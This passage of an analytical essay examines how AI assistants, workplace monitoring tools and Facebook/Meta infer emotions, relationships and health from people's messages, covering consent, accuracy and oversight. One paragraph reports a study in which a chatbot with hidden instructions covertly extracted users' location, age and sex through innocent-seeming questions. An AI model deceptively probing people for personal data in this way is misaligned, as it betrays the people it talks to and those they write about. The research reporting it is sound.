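Participants were most protective of conclusions about their relationships. Their comfort with the chatbot's provider using such conclusions averaged 3.11, compared with 4.17 for conclusions about their interests. Their comfort with advertisers using them averaged 2.09 for relationships and 2.89 for interests.

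They wanted to correct false conclusions, keep some true ones private, and have others expire when the task ended. Several also wanted the system to ask before it shared anything with another company or acted on a conclusion. The researchers propose showing people each new conclusion with its evidence, so they can reject it before the system uses it. They acknowledge that constant requests for approval could become a burden.

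The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and the researchers' tool may not make the same inferences as ChatGPT. Still, the participants' wishes seem reasonable, and a provider could meet most of them for its own users. Meeting them for the other people those users write about would be much harder.

### Assistants that can read an inbox

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, write that chatbot histories contain a lot of information about users' preferences, habits and secrets, and warn that assistants' memory features give attackers more ways to reach it. Some assistants can also search a user's mailbox, where much of the text comes from people who never chose to use the assistant.

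Suppose Dana connects a large language model to her work email and asks it to draft a reply to Martin. To choose a suitable tone, the model might infer that he is senior to her and losing patience. If he once wrote that he would miss a meeting for "another scan", it could infer that he is ill. If he mentioned staying at his brother's "for now", it could infer that he has left his wife, even if he is only staying there while his kitchen is replaced.

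These guesses may do Martin little harm if the assistant uses them only for the draft and then discards them. Dana has read the same emails and may have wondered the same things, and an assistant that recognises bad news can stop her from sending a breezy reply. The risk is greater if the assistant stores "Martin is separated" in its memory. The guess could then affect later drafts, appear in an answer to someone else who uses Dana's account, or reach another company through a connected service. A provider could also use it for advertising, as Meta does with conversations with its chatbot.

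Martin would have almost none of the controls that Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted. He can't see the conclusion, explain about the kitchen or set an expiry date, and he may not know that the assistant exists. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* argues that existing ideas of digital privacy fail when a model can infer sensitive things that users can't foresee or control. Martin is worse off because he isn't even a user. He agreed to tell Dana something when he answered her email, but that isn't consent for software to keep a profile of him.

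Mailboxes also make it easy to attach a fact to the wrong person. The mistakes with shared accounts and pasted text in Monteiro and colleagues' study could recur with forwarded messages and quoted replies. For example, the assistant could record Martin's scan as Dana's. If several of Martin's colleagues used the same provider, that provider would hold his messages from several inboxes and could technically combine them, even if its terms didn't allow it.

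An assistant could also get personal information by asking people for it. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out where its users lived and their age and sex. It told stories about itself and asked innocent-sounding follow-up questions. Over 224 conversations, it guessed 59.2% of these facts correctly, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. An assistant that writes emails for Dana could in principle do the same to Martin, who would think the questions came from her.

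Providers could prevent much of this by discarding what an assistant infers about correspondents as soon as it finishes the task. This would be slightly less convenient for Dana, because the assistant would have to work out the right tone again next time. The rule would limit lasting profiles of Martin, but the assistant could still make the same inferences from his emails.

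## Workplace software that scores employees' email and chat

Unlike the provider of an email assistant, an employer that scores its staff's messages usually has to keep the results, because it can detect a fall in a team's mood only by comparing new scores with earlier ones.

Employers can buy several kinds of software that score employees' messages. KeenCorp gives a group's email a single "engagement" score. Aware measures mood and "toxicity" in workplace chat. Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance flags individual messages that may break a law or a company rule.

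### KeenCorp and the dip of 28 June 1999

KeenCorp's software converts word patterns in a company's emails into an index, which is high when employees seem positive and engaged and low when they seem tense or withdrawn. Clients see the results as a "heat map" of their organisation. Nextgov's *What Your Boss Could Learn by Reading the Whole Company’s Emails* describes how the firm tested the index on several years of emails from Enron's top 150 executives.

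The index was lowest at the end of 2001, when Enron filed for bankruptcy. But it had also plunged on 28 June 1999, and KeenCorp's staff could not find the reason in books and reports about the collapse. In 2016, two men from the firm approached Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, after a talk in Amsterdam and asked whether anything unusual had happened on that date in 1999. Fastow said the board had spent hours discussing LJM, a set of complex transactions that would hide some of Enron's badly performing assets. LJM later contributed to the company's downfall. According to Fastow, employees never formally challenged the plan, but KeenCorp says its index shows tension from the first LJM deals onward.

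KeenCorp's staff didn't know about the board meeting when they asked about the date, so they can't have adjusted the index to fit it. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, explained their Enron curves with events they already knew about.

Still, a single match is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that something troubling happens at a large company on one working day in five, and that a vendor looks into six unexplained dips. Even if the dips are random, the chance that at least one of them falls on a troubling day is

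1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

and that is the one people will retell. If Fastow had remembered nothing, there would have been no story.

The match also doesn't show that LJM caused the dip. The executives who wrote the emails may not have known what the board was discussing, and if few emails survive from that day, a handful of irritable ones could have moved the index a lot. Since the Enron emails are public, researchers could read that day's messages to see whether anybody was worried about LJM.

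Fastow was impressed enough to invest in KeenCorp, so he is not an independent source on the software's value, though his account of what the board discussed may still be reliable.

Viktor Mirovic, KeenCorp's chief financial officer, gave the company's other example. One client's heat map suddenly lit up for a branch office. The client investigated and learned that the branch manager had started an affair with a subordinate. An employer has a legitimate interest in such an affair, because the manager may influence the subordinate's pay and promotion. But the index had at most registered a change in how people in the office wrote, and it was the client's investigation that uncovered the affair.

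Investigators may find something wrong in almost any office they examine closely. To judge whether the index helped, we would need to know how many of the offices it flagged had no serious problem, and how many of those it didn't flag had one. Nextgov reports that it was unclear how often such tools suggest a problem where none exists.

Mirovic said that KeenCorp does not collect, store or report information about individuals. That may be true of the software, but the subordinate still became part of an investigation that began with a group score. Mirovic also conceded that many companies want such information, and they can look for another supplier or build their own system.

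### Aware: group moods and named individuals

KeenCorp had about half a dozen major clients when Nextgov's article appeared. Aware, which Jeff Schumann founded in 2017, operated on a much larger scale. Its customers included Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks, Nestlé and AstraZeneca, according to Field's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*.

The seven companies on the list may not all have measured their employees' moods. Delta told CNBC that it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment and to keep legally required records. AstraZeneca said it used only Aware's search tool and did not monitor sentiment or toxicity. The other five did not respond. Aware said that Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks used its technology for governance, risk and compliance, which made up about 80% of its business.

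Aware's analytics tool continuously scored sentiment and toxicity in Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar services, and mapped which teams talked to each other most. Its models took about two weeks to learn what was normal at each new client. This presumably helped them account for differences between workplaces, since ordinary banter on a trading floor could look hostile in a hospital. It could also hide long-standing problems, because if a company's managers had always sent hostile messages, the models could treat those messages as normal.

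Schumann said this tool could not flag individual employees by name. A client might learn, for example, that workers over 40 in one part of the United States disliked a new policy because of its cost. Clients could also sort the results by division, tenure or job function, and results for a small enough group can expose one person.

Aware's second tool, eDiscovery, could name individual employees. A client would define a policy, such as one against violent threats, and could add phrases to look for. Aware's models then monitored the client's chat services for violations. When they found one, the system could give the employee's name to a person the client had chosen, such as someone in human resources. Schumann said common categories included extreme bullying and harassment, as well as insider trading at financial firms.

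The promise of anonymity therefore covered only one of the two tools. Unless its own rules prevented it, a client with both could in principle use the anonymous tool to see that a department's mood had fallen, then use the other to look for the unhappy people.

Aware held about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees and confirmed that it trained its models on clients' data. An employee's message to a colleague could therefore help improve a product for monitoring staff at other companies. On Nissenbaum's account, this is a new flow of information with a new purpose, and an employer's agreement to it does not mean that the employee has agreed.

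In 2024 the security company Mimecast bought Aware and said it would keep supporting Aware's customers and build the technology into its own products. The announcement is mostly about data leaks, impersonation and insider threats, but it also lists "employee experience management" among Aware's uses. An employer that buys such a system for security could therefore also use it to measure morale.

### Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance

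Microsoft sells a tool that looks for specific kinds of misconduct but does not give an overall mood score. It can check messages in Outlook, Teams, WhatsApp and other services, as well as what employees type to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

An administrator chooses which classifiers to use. Those for business conduct cover discrimination, profanity, threats and targeted harassment. Those for regulatory compliance cover corporate sabotage, customer complaints, gifts and entertainment, money laundering, regulatory collusion, stock manipulation and unauthorised disclosure. Most of these concern a message's content. Detecting targeted harassment comes closer to social inference, because whether an insult is an attack or a joke can depend on which colleague sent it.

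When a classifier flags a message, an investigator reads it with the key phrases highlighted. By default, codes replace the sender's and recipient's names, which Microsoft says reduces bias. The investigator can then, for example, notify the sender or remove the message from Teams, but the system takes no action by itself. Investigators can open only the policies they have permission to see, and the system keeps audit logs.

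These safeguards are useful, especially the rule that a person must look before anything happens. That rule protects Dana from an automatic reprimand over a false alarm, but a stranger at work still has to read her private message to find out that the alarm was false. The investigator may also be able to tell who is involved from the mention of Karen and the Harlow figures, even without being given the names.

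Microsoft acknowledges that the classifiers produce false positives and miss some violations. The classifiers cover 12 languages and have only basic defences against deliberate misspellings, such as numbers in place of letters. Microsoft calls the false positive and true positive rates two of its most important measures, but its overview gives no figures for either. Without them, an employer can't estimate how many flags will be wrong, even if it knows roughly how common harassment is among its staff.

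Microsoft has also dropped a classifier called "leavers", which it announced in May 2022 to detect messages in which employees explicitly say they intend to leave. It justified the classifier by saying that departing employees may take company data with them, deliberately or by accident. On 28 July Microsoft (2022) thanked customers for their feedback and said it would not go ahead with the rollout "at this time". The classifier does not appear in the current list, although several others from the same announcement do.

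The leavers classifier would have needed very little inference, because the employee has already written that they want to leave. The privacy problem is that someone who tells a trusted colleague about a job interview is relying on that colleague's discretion, and a manager who learns of it could withhold a promotion long before any resignation. A company worried about stolen files could watch for unusual downloads instead.

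The same announcement included a classifier for "workplace collusion", meant to detect references to secretive acts such as concealing information or a private conversation. "Let's keep this between us" could come from two people fixing prices, two people planning a birthday party, or an employee asking a friend about joining a union.

### The case for monitoring

Employers' best argument for scoring messages is probably that it can help detect harassment. An employee bullied by a manager may be afraid to complain to a company that trusts that manager. Christopher To of Rutgers University points out in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses* (Dunham, 2026) that software can follow a manager's messages across years and several subordinates, including messages that other colleagues never see. One victim may have only three nasty emails, while the company's servers hold thirty that the manager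 sent to different people.

Financial firms can also use Purview to look for breaches of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, which oversee US securities markets and brokers. A firm that ignored messages about insider trading could expose its clients and itself to serious harm. Monitoring also fits expectations in finance better than in most industries because, as Nextgov notes, staff there are acutely aware that a superior can read their emails.

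Adam Badawi, a legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, expects more companies to protect themselves from liability by examining messages for signs of bias, fraud and harassment.

Employers also use this software to detect distress early enough to respond, for example by hiring someone when a team is overwhelmed. Employees may not answer honestly when asked about their work, even in anonymous surveys. Vibe, an experimental program that some 500 companies tried, used keywords and emoji in Slack messages to report whether a team seemed happy, irritated or stressed, among other moods.

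Each of these reasons supports something narrower than scoring every employee on every measure. A bank's duty to look for market manipulation is a reason to check traders' messages, but not to score the mood of its catering staff. A company that wants to find overworked teams needs team averages, not a list of anxious employees.

### Chilled speech and flags that employees can't contest

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, warns that using AI to decide what counts as risky behaviour has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". This would harm employees who want to complain about pay or ask whether a project is safe, and it could also mislead the employer. If people stop complaining in writing because they know about the software, the mood score may rise even though morale is falling.

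Speaking about employee surveillance in general, not about Aware, Jutta Williams of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence told CNBC that much of it "becomes thought crime". The phrase is too strong for a search for violent threats, but it fits better when a company treats a sign of disengagement as a risk.

Williams also asked how employees can defend themselves if they are disciplined over a flagged message and can't see all the data. Schumann replied that Aware's models do not make decisions or recommendations about discipline, and that investigators receive the full context of a flag. That context helps the employee only if the company passes it on.

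Purview has a similar gap. Investigators can report a misclassified message to Microsoft, but the sender is the person best placed to explain a joke. An employer could close much of this gap by showing employees any flag it intends to act on, with the surrounding conversation, and letting them respond before it acts. It might reasonably delay this in a fraud investigation, because early notice could lead someone to destroy evidence.

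Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) that many employers use surveillance tools transparently and let employee boards review them. Others rank and score people without making this clear to them. Researchers at three US universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside firms without clearly disclosing it.

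### What good evidence would look like

One paper advises employers to ask vendors for false positive and false negative rates, preferably independently verified, and to check whether a tool works equally well for different groups of employees.

False positives are easier to measure than false negatives, because a company can have people read a sample of flagged messages, ideally with help from someone who knows the team, and count the mistakes. Even a small error rate can produce many false flags. Aware analysed more than 100 million messages, images and other items a day across its clients. If it had wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would have produced about 10,000 false flags a day.

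Missed cases are harder to count because nobody reads the messages the software doesn't flag. If one unflagged message in 10,000 is harassing, someone would have to read about 10,000 of them to find one. Testing the software on messages from harassment cases the company has already confirmed would take less work. However, somebody reported those cases, so a good result wouldn't show that the software finds the ones people are too frightened to report.

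The effects on workers are difficult to measure too. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, told the Associated Press that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and questioned why she took so long with patients. She felt "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless" and eventually went on medical leave. Her account is a serious warning, but it concerns timed appointments, not scored messages. She also described her workload as nearly impossible, and one person's account can't show how much of the harm came from the monitoring.

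Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, argues that the effect of monitoring depends on how employees already see their employer. Those who trust it may believe that monitoring is for their benefit, while those who don't see it as "Big Brother". If Hurley is right, the software will be least welcome in the companies that most need to find abusive managers. It might also be hard to generalise from a happy company that volunteered for a trial to an unhappy one.

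A better test would introduce the software in some randomly chosen offices before others and compare sickness, resignations and complaints. Researchers would still need to ask employees directly how they are treated, because a fall in abusive messages could mean that managers had become kinder or that they had switched to abusing people in person.

### Bullying managers and moods without causes

By 2026, vendors including Smarsh and Global Relay were marketing tools to detect misconduct in everyday workplace messages. Dunham describes a new category of software that uses large language models to look for bullying in emails, chats and meeting transcripts. It is meant to account for tone, context and patterns across many conversations, unlike a keyword filter. In principle, it could flag a manager who never swears but belittles the same person every week.

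The software would still miss whatever happens away from a screen. To compares this to judging a film from a few scenes, and notes that harsh words could be "a manager setting a legitimate boundary", or a joke between people who trust each other. Martin's order to stop apologising is a good example. To would use the software to decide which cases a person should look at first, but not to settle them. That seems right, given how often language models misread restrained emotions in the tests by Lv and colleagues.

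Other employers have begun to score speech. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, a chatbot in Burger King staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you.

Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner, quoted in *Employee listening* (Green, 2026), says that sentiment analysis can reveal a drop in a team's tone but not whether the workload, the manager or a reorganisation caused it. She advises employers to ask people directly as well. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gives the example of staff turnover rising from 8% to 10%. One poor manager might be responsible, but nobody can tell until the company asks employees whether they plan to stay, and why.

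Anna Tavis of New York University is more optimistic about automatic collection. She calls surveys noisy snapshots and expects data from workplace tools to replace much of their role. She has a point about timing, because an annual survey can miss a crisis that lasts three months. The claim that software can't find causes is also a little too strong. Although a score alone can't reveal them, a language model that reads the messages can identify repeated complaints about a new rota. It will do worse when employees don't write the cause down, and they are unlikely to name their manager on Slack if they know their employer scans it.

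Knowing the cause also helps only if the employer acts on it. In research by the survey company Perceptyx, which Green cites, 71% of employees said their organisation shared survey results, but only 51% said improvements followed. If a company ignores what its staff openly tell it, reading their chats would intrude on them further and probably change little.

Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, tries to separate acceptable "listening" from "monitoring" in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). He defines listening as disclosed, reported only for groups and without punitive consequences, while monitoring is often secret and can lead to punishment. A company is listening, for example, if it tells staff it will extract general themes from a quarterly webinar's chat. Granger says employers should first earn trust by acting on ordinary surveys.

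Qualtrics competes with Aware, so Granger has an interest in making the distinction sound clear. The distinction is still useful, but it depends on what the employer does with the results, and the same software could serve both purposes. Granger also recommends combining survey answers, comments and data on behaviour to predict who will perform well or leave, and it is hard to limit a prediction about who will leave to groups.

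### The Meta layoff suit

In April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the affected employees sued anonymously, alleging that they lost their jobs partly because of this kind of data. They claim that Meta used a collection of AI-assisted systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal.

The employees' suit against Meta concerns productivity scores, not estimates of feelings or relationships. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that the employees say Meta calculated these scores from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email on company devices. The complaint also mentions AI-assisted performance reviews, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' communications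 and documents.

All 26 employees suing Meta had taken protected leave, such as parental or medical leave. They argue that the systems kept scoring them while they were away, so their absence counted as poor performance. Their lawyers expect such a method to harm women more than men, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

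If the allegation is true, the error is simple. Activity data alone can't show whether a person who sends no email for three months is idle or on leave after having a baby. Meta would have known who was on leave, so it could have corrected the scores.

Meta denies that AI made the decisions. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, said in a court declaration that business leaders chose whom to dismiss, using criteria such as job level, location, skills and past performance ratings. Doan also said that nobody was selected because of leave or disability. The two accounts may overlap, because a manager can make every decision personally and still rely on a rating that software helped to produce. The parties dispute whether that happened at Meta.

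Within days of the filing, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals, although he found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits". He thought money could later compensate for most of the harms, such as lost pay and health cover. He was more concerned about four employees on visas that Meta sponsored, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had chosen those four.

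The employees' main difficulty is evidence, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened," as Orrick put it. Like most US workers, they have also signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) explains that these agreements rule out a class action and a jury. Employers say that arbitration is faster and cheaper, but it is also confidential. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer, says that even an employee who proved that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

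On 24 August, Judge Orrick said the Meta employees were unlikely to win an order preserving their jobs and benefits during the dispute. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that the employees would probably succeed, and that he thought their claims were better suited to arbitration. In arbitration, they can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. An audit could show whether scores based on email and chat affected who lost their job, but the other employees whose messages Meta may have scored might never see the result.

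## Facebook and Meta: users' emotions in research, advertising and suicide prevention

The claim that Meta scored its own staff is recent and disputed, but since at least 2012, when it was still called Facebook, the company has analysed posts on its social networks for signs of how users feel. It has done this for research, marketing and suicide prevention. It now also uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see.

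### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site, to test whether emotions spread online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time of the study.

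The News Feed already left out many posts, because friends write more than anyone can read. During the experiment, software hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each time a person loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. The hidden posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and the experiment didn't affect direct messages. Each group had a control group, from which the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

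The software identified emotional posts with LIWC, the word-counting program that psychologists also used to study break-ups. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from LIWC's positive list, so a post saying "not happy" would probably have counted as positive.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

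The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow similar bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the group that saw fewer positive posts would have a lower share of positive words than a randomly chosen person from its control group about 50.6% of the time. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were small, but point out that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

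They also concluded that friends' emotions influence "our own moods", which is harder to show by counting words. In four studies reported in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) asked young adults to report their feelings throughout the day. They compared these reports with the number of emotion words people used on Facebook and found that neither predicted the other. Human judges' ratings of the posts did predict how people felt.

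The people in the experiment may therefore have matched the tone of their feed without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry can't be the whole explanation, because hiding negative posts also led people to write more positive words. But hiding negative posts makes the feed more positive on average, so people who copied its general tone would also have written more positive words.

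### Whether the users had agreed

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's case page *In re*, the policy in force at the time did not mention research. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. The company replied that users had consented under its policy with or without the word, according to Vincent (2014) in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*.

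Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the US rules on informed consent in research. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, published after the paper caused an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish the paper. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

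EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about the experiment, and the Irish and British data protection authorities said they would look into it. The FTC would not say whether it was investigating, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists defended the experiment in *Nature*, writing that it was not "an egregious breach of either ethics or law". Meyer (2015) describes an "A/B illusion", in which people object when a company compares two versions of something but not when it imposes one untested version on everybody. Probably few people would have complained if Facebook had changed the News Feed for all its users on a hunch. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School told *Discover* that a university ethics board would probably have approved the experiment, because subtle manipulation that causes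 only minor harm does not require informed consent.

Meyer's argument is a good reason to run experiments but a weaker reason to keep them secret. The researchers could have told participants afterwards without affecting what they wrote, even if telling them in advance might have changed it. The tiny average effect doesn't rule out harm, because the effect could have been larger for a few people who were already depressed. The software also classified posts by the participants' friends, whom the researchers did not count as participants.

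### Teenagers who felt insecure

On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a 23-page internal document that Facebook confirmed was real. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), the document reportedly explained how the company could use posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity to work out when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "worthless" or "insecure". Advertisers could then reach them at "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

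The document covered Australia and New Zealand, and marketers at major Australian banks had seen it, according to TechSpot's *Facebook denies targeting people based on their emotional state*. The document also described how teenagers' moods changed over the week, from "building confidence" in the first few days to wanting to "broadcast achievements" at the weekend.

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the article misleading and said it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said a researcher had used anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. In the same post, Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review, but did not mention whether the teenagers had agreed to the research.

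Even if all of this is true, aggregation protects a teenager only from being identified. If an advertiser learns that teenagers tend to feel worst about themselves on a particular evening, it can buy ads for that evening without knowing how any one of them feels.

Eight years later, the US senator Charles Grassley published internal messages that he said made Facebook's denial appear misleading. In one exchange, the policy executive Joel Kaplan asked whether the company couldn't confirm that it didn't target "on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately" (Grassley, 2025).

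The exchange is embarrassing but ambiguous. Another employee mentioned "some level" of behavioural targeting, which suggests one possible explanation is that an advertising system that learns who responds to diet ads could end up showing them to insecure teenagers, even if nobody had created a category for insecurity. Facebook could then truthfully say that it offered no such tool and still be unable to rule out the effect.

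Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on policy at Facebook, alleged to the Senate that the company used posts, deleted posts, photos and "private conversations with friends" to identify fragile teenagers and sold advertisers access to them (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025). According to Grassley's letter, she also alleged that girls who took down a selfie were shown ads for beauty products and weight-loss supplements. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*).

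Wynn-Williams cites Facebook's application to patent a way of inferring personality from users' communications. A patent application shows only that a company wanted to protect an idea, so this one doesn't establish that Facebook read private conversations to sell ads.

### Detecting the risk of suicide

In 2017 Facebook began using machine learning to find posts by people who might be at risk of suicide. It had previously relied on friends and relatives to report such posts, but many went unreported or were reported too late.

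A list of alarming words was not enough to identify posts that showed a risk of suicide, because people also write things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself." Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains that the developers made progress when they chose better negative examples, using posts that friends had reported but trained reviewers had judged not to show a risk. These posts resemble real cases much more closely than ordinary posts do, so the program had to learn finer distinctions.

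Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) describes one set of classifiers that scored the text of a post by its similarity to confirmed cases, and another that scored the comments. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" were typical on posts by people in imminent danger, while "Call anytime" suggested a less urgent case. Another model combined these scores with details such as the time and day of the week. Friends who commented therefore supplied evidence about the writer's state of mind, probably without knowing it.

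If the final score was high enough, a trained reviewer read the post. The reviewer could tell Facebook to show the writer helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, the company might call the local authorities. Facebook's two descriptions of the system say that it scanned posts and comments but do not mention private messages. In 2021 the company added a note to each description saying that it might be outdated.

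Little is known about the system's accuracy. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) reports that Facebook said in 2017 that its AI was "more accurate" than users' reports, but neither of the company's 2018 accounts gives an error rate. Card reports more than 1,000 wellness checks in the first year or so. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide screening tool is used in the US* reports that Mark Zuckerberg later wrote that Facebook had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year.

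These figures count interventions and don't show how many lives were saved. The London Economic reports that researchers criticised the fact that the outcomes of the emergency calls and the reviewers' qualifications were not well known. To estimate the benefit, we would need to know how many of the 3,500 people were in danger, how many would have got help anyway, and how many were worse off afterwards.

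In 2018, a police officer made a woman have a mental health check after an alert from Facebook, although she repeatedly said she did not intend to harm herself. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) warns of needless confinement, violent confrontations with police and even an increased risk of suicide.

Facebook did not run the system in the EU. VICE News's *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* reports that the company would not confirm why, but that a legal expert pointed to Europe's stricter rules on health information. Becker's Hospital Review attributes the decision to the General Data Protection Regulation and its consent requirements. WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU* suggests that Facebook could have asked users to opt in, or argued that saving lives was a legitimate interest that outweighed their privacy.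 Users outside the EU could not opt out. Business Insider reports that US health privacy law did not protect the risk scores because it applies to organisations such as hospitals.

### Whether saving lives justifies scanning without consent

There is a serious case for scanning posts without asking each user. A death can't be undone, and people in a crisis may be the least likely to sign up for a warning system. *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022) points out that young people often express suicidal thoughts online that they don't mention to a doctor. It adds that many suicide attempts result from illness and are not free choices that others must respect.

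Halsband and Heinrichs compare Facebook to Dave, whose company maintains bridges and uses cameras to look for damage. If Dave happens to see someone climb over the railing, he must call the emergency services, but he has no duty to watch for such people all day. Suppose he nevertheless buys better cameras, has staff watch them around the clock and goes out to help people himself. His intentions are good, but he now knows very private things about strangers and isn't bound by the confidentiality rules that apply to rescue workers.

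Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Facebook has no duty to search for people at risk, and that being willing to search doesn't automatically give it the right to. Overriding someone's privacy for their own good is acceptable only if there is no morally better alternative and the method restricts their autonomy as little as possible. To judge this, independent experts would have to test the system, including whether it makes more mistakes about minorities. Halsband and Heinrichs also want reviewers to keep names confidential and users to accept explicitly that Facebook may call the emergency services. Adding a clause to the terms of service might achieve little, however, because the contagion experiment showed that such terms are a poor guide to what people think they have agreed to.

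Offering a helpline number needs much less evidence than sending the police, because a mistaken offer does little harm. The possible benefit of preventing suicide also doesn't justify using the same risk scores for advertising or research.

The argument is weaker for private messages. A camera on a bridge films a place where anyone might walk past, and a post may be visible to hundreds of friends. Someone who confides in one friend has chosen who should know, and might stop confiding if software could alert the police.

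Scanning posts therefore seems defensible if users can opt out, outsiders can test the system and the company uses the scores only for suicide prevention. Some people in danger would have opted out, which is a real drawback, but a choice they made when they were well deserves respect. Facebook's system outside Europe did not meet these conditions. The Petrie-Flom Center (2018) asked companies to disclose at least the factors behind their predictions and the outcomes of their interventions, which would have been a first step.

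### Conversations with Meta AI

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's typed and spoken interactions with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. The change took effect on 16 December in most regions. At the time of the announcement, more than a billion people were using its assistant, Meta AI, every month.

Meta's example is a user who chats with its AI chatbot about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out, according to Fortune's *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025). Meta excluded conversations from before 16 December and, at least initially, users in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Chatbot conversations on WhatsApp affect a person's other Meta accounts only if the person has linked the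 accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. This protection is useful, but it relies on software to identify these conversations, and the software will sometimes make mistakes. The promise covers only ads, so it leaves open whether such conversations can affect which posts a user sees.

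The list doesn't include relationships, or emotions that aren't a health matter. A woman who asks Meta AI whether her husband has lost interest in her has not mentioned an excluded topic, but an advertiser of dating apps or divorce services might value the answer. Meta's announcement does not say that the company will draw such conclusions. If the company did, many users would probably object, since participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were less comfortable with advertisers using conclusions about their relationships than about their interests.

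Users received notice several weeks in advance, and anyone who objects can stop using the assistant. That is easier than refusing to use an employer's software, because nobody's salary depends on using the assistant. But the woman's husband has no say in what she tells Meta AI.

### Finding a partner from a list of friends

A user's Facebook friends may reveal their marriage even if they never mention it to Meta AI. Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, tested this on about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner in their profile. They hid the partner's identity and tried to work it out using only the user's friend list and the links among those friends.

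A user's partner tends to know people from separate parts of the user's life. The person with the most mutual friends is often a colleague or a former classmate, because everyone in such a group knows everyone else. Backstrom and Kleinberg therefore measured dispersion, which is the number of pairs of mutual friends who are not linked to each other and have no friends in common within the user's network except the user and the possible partner.

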